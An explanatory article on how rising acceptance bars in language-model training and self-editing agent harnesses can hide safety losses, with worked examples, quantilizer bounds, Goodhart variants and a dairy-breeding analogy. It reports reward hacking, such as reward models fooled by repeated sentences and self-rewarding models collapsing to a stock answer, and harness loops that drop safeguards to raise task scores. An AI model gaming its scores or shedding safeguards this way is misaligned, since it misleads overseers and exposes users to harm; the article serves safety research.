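# Rising acceptance bars in AI training and their hidden costs to safety

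## What an acceptance bar is and how it moves

An acceptance bar is the score that an output, an update or a whole model must reach before a training method keeps it. Candidates that fall short are discarded or, in some methods, used to teach the model what to avoid. Acceptance bars are common in language model training and in the newer practice of letting AI agents rewrite their own instructions. The bar often rises as the system improves, so an answer good enough to keep in an early round fails in a later one. A score covers only some of what people want from a system and may leave out safety, so a rising bar could make systems less safe in ways the score does not measure.

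The bar is one part of an acceptance rule, which engineers also call a gate. The rule is the full procedure for deciding whether to keep a candidate, and it also includes the data behind the score and whatever the candidate has to compete with. The acceptance rate, written q, is the share of candidates that clear the bar. Suppose a model's four answers to a question score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A bar at 0.45 keeps one of the four, so q is 0.25. After more training, the answers score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The same bar now keeps all four, so q is 1. Bars are usually raised because they no longer reject anything.

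### The systems involved

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a function that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a reply, so the policy is the model being trained. A reward model is a second model that developers train on human judgements about which of two replies is better. It can then give any reply a number. This number is a proxy score, which is a measured score used for selection as a stand-in for the quality people want. A held-out score comes from data or a judge not used in the selection.

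Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces in three steps, which Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher rewards. They usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because optimising too hard for the reward can lead to overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising after real quality stops improving. Lambert writes that leading models now go through many rounds of training.

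In self-training, which is simpler, the model produces its own training data, a filter removes the bad examples, and the model learns from the rest. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled many solutions to math and coding problems, kept those that an automatic check marked correct, fine-tuned a model on them, and repeated the cycle a few times.

Self-editing agents keep the model fixed and change its harness, the prompts, notes, tools and rules that together make the model an agent. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe a four-stage loop of diagnosing failures, proposing edits, validating them and deploying those that pass. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model that does the work also proposes the edits, and an edit is added to the harness only if it satisfies a rule against regressions.

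### Five ways a bar rises

The simplest way to raise the bar is to plan a schedule of absolute thresholds. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, filtering machine translations with a rising cut-off. Because developers choose the thresholds, the bar can rise whether or not the model has improved. A schedule also needs graded scores. Singh and colleagues point out that with pass-or-fail scoring, every threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same solutions, so their own filter never changed between rounds.

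A developer can instead fix the share of samples to keep, and the cut-off then depends on the scores. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) drew K replies to each prompt and fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward, which sets the acceptance rate at 1/K. With four replies and the scores above, this rule keeps the 0.5 answer in the early group. In the later group it keeps the 0.8 answer, and an answer worth 0.5 comes last. The cut-off rises because the model has improved, without anyone raising a threshold. Ranking also makes the method less sensitive to the scale of the reward, but the method always keeps one reply per prompt, even when all of them are bad.

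How the developer pools the samples also affects which replies are kept. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four replies to each, where five of the twenty replies are kept. Taking the best reply to each prompt keeps scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five best overall keeps 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The acceptance rate is the same, but the second rule takes two replies from one easy prompt and none from the hardest, so the model misses whatever it would have learned from the hardest prompt.

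Other methods compare a candidate with the version now in use. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) includes a game-playing system modelled on AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. In that system, a challenger plays the current best player and replaces it only if the lower end of a roughly 95 per cent confidence interval on its win rate is above one half. Self-editing agents apply a similar test to task scores. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a new harness replaces the old one only if it beats the old one by more than a set threshold on a separate validation set.

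That threshold is the required gain, which Hamm and Zhang (2026) call the margin in *TAME*. Each accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent, so the bar rises with every acceptance. If the incumbent scores 0.60 and the required gain is 0.02, the first candidate needs at least 0.62. After five acceptances, the incumbent scores at least 0.70 and the next candidate needs at least 0.72. With exact scores that cannot exceed 1, the loop can accept at most twenty candidates. Real scores, however, are estimates. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts a replacement as reliable only if it raises the expected reward across the tasks users bring, and a validation set only samples those tasks. Some rules also check each category of behaviour against a reference level, or anchor, which may be the level of the incumbent, the level of the starting version or the best level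 reached.

The group average, which *DeepSeekMath* made popular, works differently enough to need its own example below.

Finally, developers can raise a performance target between rounds, for example by requiring an agent to solve 60 per cent of its tasks in one round and 70 per cent in the next. Such a target applies to the whole system, whereas a filter judges one output at a time. A system can meet the target with many different mixtures of strong and weak behaviour. There is little direct evidence on this kind of bar. The nearest case is *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which concerns a method for steering a model's replies as it writes them, without training rounds. Raising the required level of one reward made replies win or tie more often on that reward and less often on a second, baseline reward. The gain on the first reward levelled off at high thresholds.

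### The group average, worked through

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has since become a standard way to train models on reasoning. For each prompt the method draws a group of answers from the current model (64 per question in the original experiments), scores them all, and compares each with the group's average. An answer's advantage is

advantage = (its score − the group's mean) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

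GRPO makes an answer more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. The average that separates these two groups is a bar in a slightly loose sense, because GRPO doesn't discard any answers.

The early group's scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. The answer that scored 0.5 is 0.15 above the mean, so its advantage is about +1.34 and training reinforces it. Some rounds later, the improved model answers the same prompt with scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean is now 0.65, so an answer that scores 0.5 is 0.15 below it and has an advantage of about −1.34. Training now discourages this answer as strongly as it once encouraged it, even if the wording is identical, because the other answers in the group score higher.

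This reversal depends on graded scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning for language models, gives a pass-or-fail example in which four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and each correct attempt has an advantage of 1. If three of four attempts succeed later in training, the mean rises to 0.75 and the advantage of a correct attempt falls to about 0.58. When all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the advantage of a correct attempt can therefore shrink to zero but never become negative.

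A moving average can also be too low. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, point out that a wrong answer earns a positive advantage whenever the rest of its group is worse, which happens often on hard problems and early in training. If correct work starts at 0.6 in the example, every answer in the early group is wrong, but GRPO still reinforces the one worth 0.5. They add a fixed floor, the minimum score for correct work, and set the bar at the floor or the group mean, whichever is higher. With a floor of 0.6, the 0.5 answer falls short in both groups. The researchers trained models to judge solutions in either mathematics or coding, and the models trained with the floor did better than GRPO-trained ones on the other subject. Once the group mean passes the floor, however, the method behaves exactly like GRPO, so the bar still rises as the model improves.

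### What the bar can miss

A hidden tradeoff is a loss of safety or quality that the acceptance rule does not detect as the proxy score rises. Such losses happen easily when the rule uses an average. Hamm and Zhang had a language model edit prompts for several categories of reasoning task and accepted edits based only on the average score. In 13 of 30 runs, at least one category suffered a serious loss along the way while the average rose. Users of the intermediate versions would have encountered these failures, but none was visible in the final prompt, so inspecting only that prompt would have missed them. The experiment covered only reasoning tasks and does not show a loss of safety, though the same averaging would apply if one category were refusing harmful requests.

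Safety can also decline before anyone is harmed. A safety margin is how much can still go wrong before a system breaks a stated safety limit. It has two forms, which need different measurements.

Slack is the distance between a measured safety level and the minimum allowed. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about images under two explicit limits, one on how much it helps with harmful requests and one on how often it declines harmless ones. Suppose the limit on harmful help is 0.05 and the model measures 0.02, which leaves a slack of 0.03. An update that raises the measurement to 0.04 still passes any check against the limit, but it uses up two thirds of the slack.

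Redundancy is the number of further safeguards that must fail before harm exceeds a set limit. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied an agent whose notes contained login credentials, some of them belonging to other people, and whose harness held four written safeguards against misusing them. With the main model tested, either of two safeguards was enough to keep harm below the limit, so redundancy was two. Deleting one of them lowers redundancy to one, but measured harm hardly changes because the other still works, and the slack still looks adequate. A gate that measures only present harm has almost no way to detect the loss.

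### Three claims about a fall in safety

If a model's acceptance bar rises over five rounds while the share of harmful requests it refuses drops from 98 to 93 per cent, the two changes happened together, but the higher bar did not necessarily cause the drop. Longer training or a poor training method could have caused it under any bar, and if the test was small, the drop might be noise.

The claim that safety fell because performance rose is true only if the changes that improve performance also remove protection. One clear case is a simulated operations service built by So and colleagues, where an agent had to clear out old files and locks without deleting anything still in use. With only three steps allowed per task, their main model solved 30 per cent of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards in place and 100 per cent with none, because the safeguards used up steps that the work needed.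 Under those conditions, any method that selects hard for task success will tend to drop the safeguards, whether its bar moves or stays fixed.

Of these claims, only "safety fell because of how the bar was set" is about the bar itself. The cleanest evidence for it would be two systems that reach the same performance after the same amount of training under different bars, with one less safe than the other. An experiment by So and colleagues provides part of this evidence. They took a safeguard that lowered the agent's task success by about 15 points and varied the number of tasks used to compare the old harness with the new. The gate accepted a new harness only if the improvement was statistically significant. All six runs kept the safeguard with 20 tasks per comparison, and all six lost it with 40. A larger test can establish a smaller gain, so the 40-task gate was in effect the lower bar,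 yet it produced the less safe agents. This is a reason not to assume that a higher bar always reduces safety more. But removing the safeguard also raised task success. The experiment therefore shows that the acceptance rule can determine whether an agent trades safety for performance, and leaves open whether the rule would reduce safety at equal performance.

If better performance itself reduces safety, developers can't avoid the tradeoff by setting the performance bar differently. They must give up some performance, add a separate safety check, or find a safeguard that sacrifices less performance. If the harm comes from how the bar is set, they can change the rule and keep the performance.

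## What selection above a bar does to qualities nobody scores

When a filter keeps only the highest-scoring replies, those replies also differ from the rest in qualities that nobody scored. They might be longer, more confident or less safe. The acceptance rate q limits how large such a difference can be. Its likely size also depends on how the unscored quality varies with the score, especially among the highest scores.

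### The worst case is a factor of 1/q

Suppose a model produces a reply y with probability P(y), and a filter keeps a share q of all its replies. Among the accepted replies, the probability of y is P(y)/q if y clears the bar and zero if it does not, so no reply becomes more than 1/q times as common as before. The same limit therefore holds for any cost that cannot be negative, such as the chance that a reply leaks a password:

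expected cost among accepted replies ≤ expected cost among all replies ÷ q.

Keeping one reply in ten can raise the average harm per reply at most tenfold, and only if every harmful reply clears the bar. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is or how to measure it.

This is the bound behind quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in the paper *Quantilizers*. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer as an agent that picks a random action from the top few per cent of a reference distribution, ranked by expected utility. The reference might be the actions a human would be likely to take. Taylor was concerned with AI systems whose goals leave out something important, such as a trading program that makes money without regard for whether it crashes the market. An agent that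 picks from the top 10 per cent has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the reference distribution, and for the top 1 per cent the limit is 100 times. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility. If q is the fraction the agent picks from, the limit means that an action can have at most 1/q times its original probability, so the best strategy gives this maximum to the highest-ranked actions and nothing to the others. A filter that keeps a fixed share of a model's replies works the same way, with the unfiltered model as the reference.

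The bound is a multiple of the original cost, so it gives little protection when that cost is already high. A commenter on *when to use quantilization* imagines choosing among teachers who all exploit the performance metric as far as they can. Picking at random from the best-scoring tenth would not help much. The bound also applies only to costs, so a filter can reduce an unscored benefit to nothing. Where a benefit has a maximum, developers can treat the shortfall from that maximum as a cost. If a model handles 99 per cent of dangerous requests properly, the shortfall is 1 per cent, and a filter with q of 0.1 can raise it to 10 per cent at most.

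The same limit applies to choosing the best of N replies, with q equal to 1/N. *Whether or Where?* (2026) expresses the average level of an unscored quality, such as harm, in the chosen reply as a weighted average over score ranks. The rank u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and each rank has the weight N × u^(N−1). The largest weight is N, at the top rank, so the best of ten replies has, on average, at most ten times the harm of an average reply.

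Repeated filtering weakens the bound quickly. If the next model reproduces the accepted replies exactly and the filter again keeps a share q, the bound after k rounds is q to the power of minus k. Five rounds at a q of 0.5 give a factor of 32, and three rounds at 0.1 give 1,000. If the scoring stays the same, those three rounds are equivalent to one cut that keeps the top thousandth of the original replies. After two rounds at 0.1, the bound allows a harm that starts at 1 per cent to reach 100 per cent. Separate decisions compound in the same way, which is one reason Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If harm comes only from one pair of actions, two independent choices at a q of 0.1 can make that pair 100 times as likely.

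Researchers often measure how far training has moved a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new model's replies. A filter that accepts a fraction q of replies multiplies the probability of each accepted reply by 1/q, so the divergence is ln(1/q) nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That is 0.69 nats for a q of 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1 and 4.61 for 0.01. Over k rounds, the divergences add up to k × ln(1/q).

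The usual penalty for drift in RLHF limits the same KL distance, but it protects much less than a filter does. If a disastrous reply has a probability of one in a million, a filter with q of 0.1 can raise that to one in 100,000 at most. Another kind of update could raise it to one in five while moving the model only 2.26 nats, slightly less than the filter does. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove an extreme version of this. If a reward model's errors include enough very large values, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward at almost no KL distance without becoming more useful. Even for a filter, the 1/q limit covers only the accepted replies. A model fine-tuned on them may generalise to behaviour that none of them contained.

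### How far a correlated trait moves

Selection changes most unscored qualities much less than it could in the worst case. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the average of a quality changes by exactly its covariance with acceptance, divided by the acceptance rate q. When that covariance is zero, the average doesn't change. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) uses an identity of this form for best-of-N sampling to work out how selection changes a model's calibration gap, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy.

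A simple model turns this into a prediction. Suppose the score and an unscored trait are jointly normal, with correlation r. A candidate one standard deviation above average on the score is then, on average, r standard deviations above average on the trait. If z is the cut-off that leaves a share q above it, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point, the accepted candidates lie on average φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean score. Breeders call this quantity the selection intensity. The expected shift in the unscored trait is

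shift = r × φ(z)/q, in standard deviations.

The selection intensity is 0.80 when q is 0.5, 1.75 when q is 0.1 and 2.67 when q is 0.01. With a correlation of 0.3, the expected shifts in the unscored trait are 0.24, 0.53 and 0.80 standard deviations. Tightening selection from the top half to the top hundredth makes the worst case fifty times larger, but the expected shift only a little over three times larger.

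The effect of several rounds depends largely on whether training creates new variation. If the second model only reproduces what the first filter accepted, two rounds at a q of 0.1 amount to one cut at 0.01, and the second round adds 0.91 to the intensity. If the new candidates vary as widely around their new average as the original ones did around theirs, the second round adds another 1.75, and the unscored trait can move by the same amount every round.

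### Milk and fertility in dairy cattle

Animal breeding produces something close to this steady movement, because each generation brings new combinations of genes. When breeders select for one trait and another changes as a result, they call that change a correlated response.

American Holstein cattle are a well-documented case. According to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, annual milk yield per cow rose by 79 per cent between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. Fertility fell almost linearly over the same period, and by 2004 cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. Better feeding or changes in farm management could have contributed to these trends, but the University of Minnesota had kept an unselected line of Holsteins since 1964 alongside a line selected for milk, under the same conditions. Yield and fertility did not change in the unselected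 line, while both followed the national trend in the selected line.

The genetic link behind this fall is fairly weak. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites 2014 estimates of −0.18 for the genetic correlation between protein production and daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period. Genes accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in that rate. If breeders could rank cows perfectly by their genes for protein and kept the top tenth, fertility would fall by 0.32 genetic standard deviations, or about 0.06 of the standard deviation seen across the herd. Such a small loss is hard to notice in one generation but builds up over forty years. Breeders also expected better management to make up for any decline, an expectation that *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* describes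 as wrong in hindsight.

The decline later reversed, and pregnancy rates have risen since 2000. The United States introduced a national genetic evaluation of daughter pregnancy rate in 2003, as *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index summarizing fertility outcomes* recounts, and breeders gave fertility and health more weight. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* credits part of the rise to selection and part to management, because the observed rates improved more than the genetic ones. Breeding for milk therefore didn't have to lower fertility. The decline came from selecting on milk alone, and scoring fertility as well helped to reverse it.

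### A harm rate of one in a hundred

The same formula gives a surprisingly large change when the unscored quality is a rare harm. Suppose the hidden risk of replies follows a normal curve, and the riskiest 1 per cent, those more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, are harmful. A filter then keeps the best-scoring 10 per cent.

If the correlation between score and risk is 0.3, a typical accepted reply is 1.75 standard deviations above the average score and therefore 0.53 above the average risk. Its risk varies around that level with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95. The reply is harmful if its risk exceeds that level by at least (2.33 − 0.53) ÷ 0.95 = 1.89 of these standard deviations, which has a probability of 3.0 per cent. Averaging over all accepted replies gives 3.1 per cent. If the correlation is −0.3, the required excess rises to 2.99 standard deviations and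 the harm rate falls to about 0.15 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for two other acceptance rates.

| Share accepted (q) | Harm rate at correlation +0.3 | At 0 | At −0.3 | Worst case (1/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 1% | 0.40% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 1% | 0.15% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 1% | 0.06% | 100% |

A shift of half a standard deviation triples the harm rate because harmful replies lie far out in the tail. A correlation of 0.3 with the hidden risk is also easy to overlook, because developers usually have only a label of harmful or harmless for each reply, and the correlation with that label is only 0.08.

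### Why the relationship can change near the top

The table applies one correlation at every score, but often no single correlation holds across all scores. The best-known account of this problem is Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the problem, two of which require only a rule that keeps whatever scores above a threshold.

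Regressional Goodhart occurs because an imperfect score is partly noise. Selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors, so the accepted candidates are less good than their scores suggest. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.5, candidates two standard deviations above average on the score are on average only one above on quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows that when the noise comes from a small test, it also distorts later comparisons. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Taller players are still better on average, and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that a measure which keeps working has hardly failed. The correlation is weaker among the accepted candidates because their scores are closer together, so a correlation of 0.3 overall becomes about 0.13 within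 the top tenth. But each extra point of score still brings the same average gain in quality, so this form alone makes a higher bar less rewarding, not harmful.

Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. It occurs when selection pushes candidates into a range where the score no longer relates to quality as it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this with wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so people who learned in ordinary weather how readings relate to damage would misjudge storms. *Embedded Agency* adds that this form is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. A rising bar makes it more likely, because each round accepts candidates less like those on which developers first checked the score.

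The other two forms arise when someone acts on the system as well as selecting from it. In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the score without raising the quality that the score used to correlate with. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different aims manipulates the score. The 2022 experiments used models too weak to do this, and the paper warned that its results might not carry over to stronger ones. Both forms can arise in a loop that began as simple filtering, because training on accepted replies changes what the model produces next.

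The danger of selecting for very high scores depends largely on how the errors are distributed. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. When errors have heavy tails and quality does not, an extremely high score usually comes from an ordinary candidate with an enormous error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) compared several combinations in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When errors and quality were both normally distributed, a stricter bar kept raising expected quality, though the correlation among the top candidates slowly shrank towards zero. When errors were exponential and quality had a maximum, the gains levelled off. When errors followed a power law, which has a very heavy tail, and quality had the same maximum, expected quality rose at first and then fell sharply to what it would have been without any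 selection. When quality had a heavier tail than the errors, the correlation among the top candidates approached 1, and selection worked better as the bar rose.

They also offer a rough guide for the heavy-tailed case. If the overall correlation between score and quality is ρ, selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the smallest share this guide supports is about half the candidates. Selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few scores in language model training could reach.

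It is unclear whether reward models have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues assumed that errors are independent of quality and that quality has no upper limit. They proved that, as developers keep raising a threshold, expected quality returns to the starting average if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, and rises without limit if they are light-tailed. They then tested two reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 ordinary model outputs looked roughly normal, although its scores for random text were more ambiguous. This is reassuring about those models, but the researchers expect that real errors are not independent of quality.

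Whether a score's errors are independent of true quality matters a great deal for safety. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, a better candidate is always at least as likely to clear the bar as a worse one. Setting the bar too high can then lose the gain from a lower bar, but it cannot make the accepted candidates worse on average than the unfiltered ones, however heavy the tails. If true quality includes safety, selection can therefore lower average quality only when the errors depend on quality. This seems likely for many performance scores. For instance, a reply that helps with a dangerous request may score well because it is so helpful.

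Selection can fail in this way even when scores are normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the highest-scoring correct answers with the highest-scoring wrong ones, and shows that the wrong ones can come out ahead if their scores vary more. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. The correct ones score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. With a bar at 1, 62 per cent of the accepted answers are correct, but with a bar at 3 only 25 per cent are, half the rate without any filter.

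El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the loss has no limit in principle, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In a small simulation of a recommendation system, they drew 100,000 candidate algorithms and scored them with a measure that underestimated how far users' tastes drift towards whatever they see. The measure correlated at 0.8 with true user satisfaction. The algorithm that scored highest on it had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available had 56,539.

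### When a higher bar costs safety

Raising a bar slightly removes the candidates that had only just passed. Average harm among the accepted candidates rises if those removed were less harmful than the rest, and falls if they were more harmful. The effect therefore depends on how harm varies with score from the bar upwards, and the correlation between harm and score across all candidates can be misleading.

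Suppose that 1.5 per cent of replies are harmful in the lower-scoring half, 0.3 per cent in the next 49 per cent, and 10 per cent in the top 1 per cent. About 1 per cent are harmful overall, and higher-scoring replies are, on the whole, less often harmful. Keeping the top half cuts the harm rate to 0.5 per cent. Keeping the top tenth raises it to 1.3 per cent, and keeping the top hundredth raises it to 10 per cent. A developer who saw the first filter improve safety would have good reason to try a stricter one, but either stricter filter would make the model less safe than no filter.

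A higher bar must cost safety when no safe candidate can reach it. In the simulated operations service of So and colleagues, where the safeguards used up steps that the work needed, any bar above 30 per cent task success rejects the fully protected agent, whatever the correlation among the other candidates. (If developers also set an explicit safety limit, the performance they give up to meet it has a measurable shadow price.)

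If harm is equally common at every score, raising the bar doesn't change its average rate, though it may appear to in small samples. If harm keeps getting rarer all the way up to the highest scores, raising the bar makes the system safer. This could happen when the same carelessness causes both wrong answers and dangerous ones. Occasionally the improvement comes from the very highest scores. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* notes that a selection process that usually worsens calibration can improve it when N is large, if the highest-scoring replies are of a rare kind that happens to be well calibrated.

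To tell these cases apart, developers need to measure harm separately in narrow bands of the score near the bar. *Whether or Where?* similarly estimates how often answers are correct at each score rank. When the bar is high, measuring harm this way takes many samples, because few candidates score near the bar. A sample of 10,000 replies contains only 100 from the top 1 per cent, and if the harm rate there is 1 per cent, about one of them will be harmful. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a warning sign that is easier to obtain because it uses only the scores. It suits cases where correct and incorrect answers form separate groups, but may not work where wrong answers score higher on average.

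## Self-training on outputs that pass a rising filter

ReST, the machine translation method of Gulcehre and colleagues, is a simple example of a filter with a rising threshold. It dates from 2023 and used small models, but its separate steps make it easier to see what each one adds.

### How ReST raises its threshold

The method starts from a model trained on human translations and alternates between two steps, Grow and Improve. In the Grow step, the model writes many translations of every sentence in the training set, and these are pooled with the human translations. For IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English benchmark, the researchers generated 100 translations per sentence. A reward model, Metric X, then scores the translations on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 during training.

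In the Improve step, the researchers drop every translation that scores below a threshold and fine-tune the model on the rest. They then raise the threshold and repeat, each time starting from the model they have just trained. The thresholds come from the list 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, where 0 keeps the whole pool, and shorter runs skip the lowest values. The first threshold above 0 has to exceed the pool's average score, so that a model imitating the remaining translations will score higher than the model that wrote the pool. Each higher threshold leaves better data but less of it. Language models overfit quickly on small datasets, so the researchers lower the learning rate as the threshold rises.

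Suppose that 40 per cent of a pool scores above 0.7, 10 per cent above 0.9 and 1 per cent above 0.99. As the threshold rises, the share kept, q, falls from 0.4 to 0.01, and the largest possible increase in an unscored harm, 1/q, rises from 2.5 times to 100 times. Every threshold applies to the same pool, so these factors don't multiply, and the last threshold alone sets the limit. In a second Grow step, however, the improved model writes a new pool, and keeping only 1 per cent of that would raise the limit from 100 times to 10,000 times. The number of Grow steps therefore matters more to the worst case than the number of thresholds.

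On IWSLT 2014, the model trained only on human translations earned an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Imitating its own output from the unfiltered pool raised this by only one point, to 71.9. Four Improve steps raised the reward to 77.8, and a second Grow step with further filtering raised it to 83.1.

Human raters scored the translations from 0 to 6. They preferred every version of ReST to the starting model, but their ranking of the versions did not match the reward model's. They gave the highest scores after one Grow step, although the second step raised the reward further.

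Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model grew less reliable as the translations became less like those it was trained on. They had already found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised a translation's reward, whatever its quality. Scores also varied widely among translations that people rated poorly, probably because the reward model was trained mostly on good ones. When the researchers took a model after three Improve steps and picked the best of 200 translations by reward, the result received the maximum possible score, higher than the human reference translations. At that score, researchers can't use the reward to tell a better translation from one that scores well because of the reward model's flaws. They suggest retraining the reward model on human judgements of the new samples, as iterated RLHF does.

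This is a clear case of overoptimisation, but the experiment doesn't show that a higher bar caused it. The second Grow step also doubled the number of samples from 16 million to 32 million and added more training and another pass through the thresholds. Separating these possible causes would require a run that has a second Grow step but keeps the threshold low, with people rating the results.

A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning suggests that the filter offered some protection. With about as much data as one Grow step provides, reinforcement learning reached a reward of only 71.6, yet its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points. ReST's BLEU score did not change. The 1/q limit, which ordinary reinforcement learning lacks, could explain the difference.

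### Fixed shares and fixed tests

Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT, which keeps a fixed share of replies, as a special case of ReST with one Improve step for each Grow step. In their experiments, applying several rising thresholds to each pool earned more reward than applying one, but they compared the two only on reward, which had already diverged from human judgement. RAFT draws new samples every round, so the largest possible increase in a harm multiplies with each round. Keeping the best of four replies for five rounds can make a harm up to 1,024 times as common, while cutting a single ReST pool to its top hundredth can make it up to 100 times as common.

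The ReST experiments included a similar filter that ranked each sentence's translations separately, so that hard sentences kept some training data. Stricter percentile cut-offs raised the reward, but the gains became small beyond the 90th percentile. Moving the cut-off from the 90th to the 99th percentile would multiply the worst case by ten for little extra reward.

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST into ReST-EM, which uses a fixed pass-or-fail check. As the model improves, more of its solutions pass, so each round of filtering changes its output less. If the model solves 40 per cent of its problems, filtering can make any kind of output at most 2.5 times as common. At 60 per cent, the limit falls to about 1.7 times. They also restarted from the original model in every round, so that only the accepted solutions carried over, and kept at most ten solutions per problem to stop easy problems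 from dominating the training data.

Even with a fixed bar, performance on new problems sometimes fell. On MATH, a set of competition problems, test accuracy rose over three rounds. On APPS, a set of coding problems, training accuracy kept rising, but test accuracy fell in the second round, as did accuracy on HumanEval, another coding benchmark. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS supplied only 2,342 training problems against 7,500 for MATH. Because a proxy score can rise while a held-out score falls even under a fixed bar, a similar pattern under a rising bar is weak evidence that raising the bar caused it.

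Restarting the model each round also mattered. When the researchers instead carried it forward from round to round, as ReST does, it did about as well on APPS but much worse on HumanEval. Both versions used the same filter and problems, so the difference came from how training used the accepted solutions.

A correctness test that checks only the final answer can also accept faulty reasoning. In early experiments, Singh and colleagues gave the model the correct answers to hard problems and asked for solutions that reached them. This produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. Such a test accepts all of these solutions, and the model then learns from them.

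### When the model sets its own bar

All these methods rely on a judge outside the model. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) removed that judge in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Their model writes 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common final answer and 0 otherwise.

This works when the majority is usually right. But suppose the right answer is 9, and of the 32 answers, 14 are 7, 10 are 9, and the rest are scattered. The average reward is 14/32, or 0.44, and training makes the answer 7 more common. If all 32 answers eventually become 7, the average reward rises from 0.44 to 1 while accuracy falls from 0.31 to 0. The acceptance rate also reaches 1, so the bar has become easier to clear while the rising score looks like steady progress.

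The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not seen. On two of the sets, its best accuracy roughly matched that of a model trained with the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same moment, the model's reward to itself and its KL distance from the starting model both jumped. By then it was writing almost random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question. A model that always gives the same answer earns the highest possible reward because its answers always match one another. A similar collapse occurred on MATH when training went beyond two passes through the data.

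Longer training alone cannot explain the collapse. The same model, trained on the same DAPO problems against the true answers, kept improving gradually past the point where the self-rewarded one declined. In another version, the researchers trained the model against stored majority answers from the original model. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was about the same. The stored answers also contained mistakes, but they didn't shift as the model changed. The collapse therefore came from judging the model by answers that changed with it.

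The researchers could also tell when to stop training from a labelled sample of 1 per cent of the problems. Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse, even over three full passes. This also worked when they chose the easy problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed, which needs no labels. They suggest that on hard problems a model becomes consistent more easily than it becomes correct.

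### Safety along self-improvement runs

None of these experiments measured safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured it in several self-improving systems and found that it declined in models, memories, tools and workflows.

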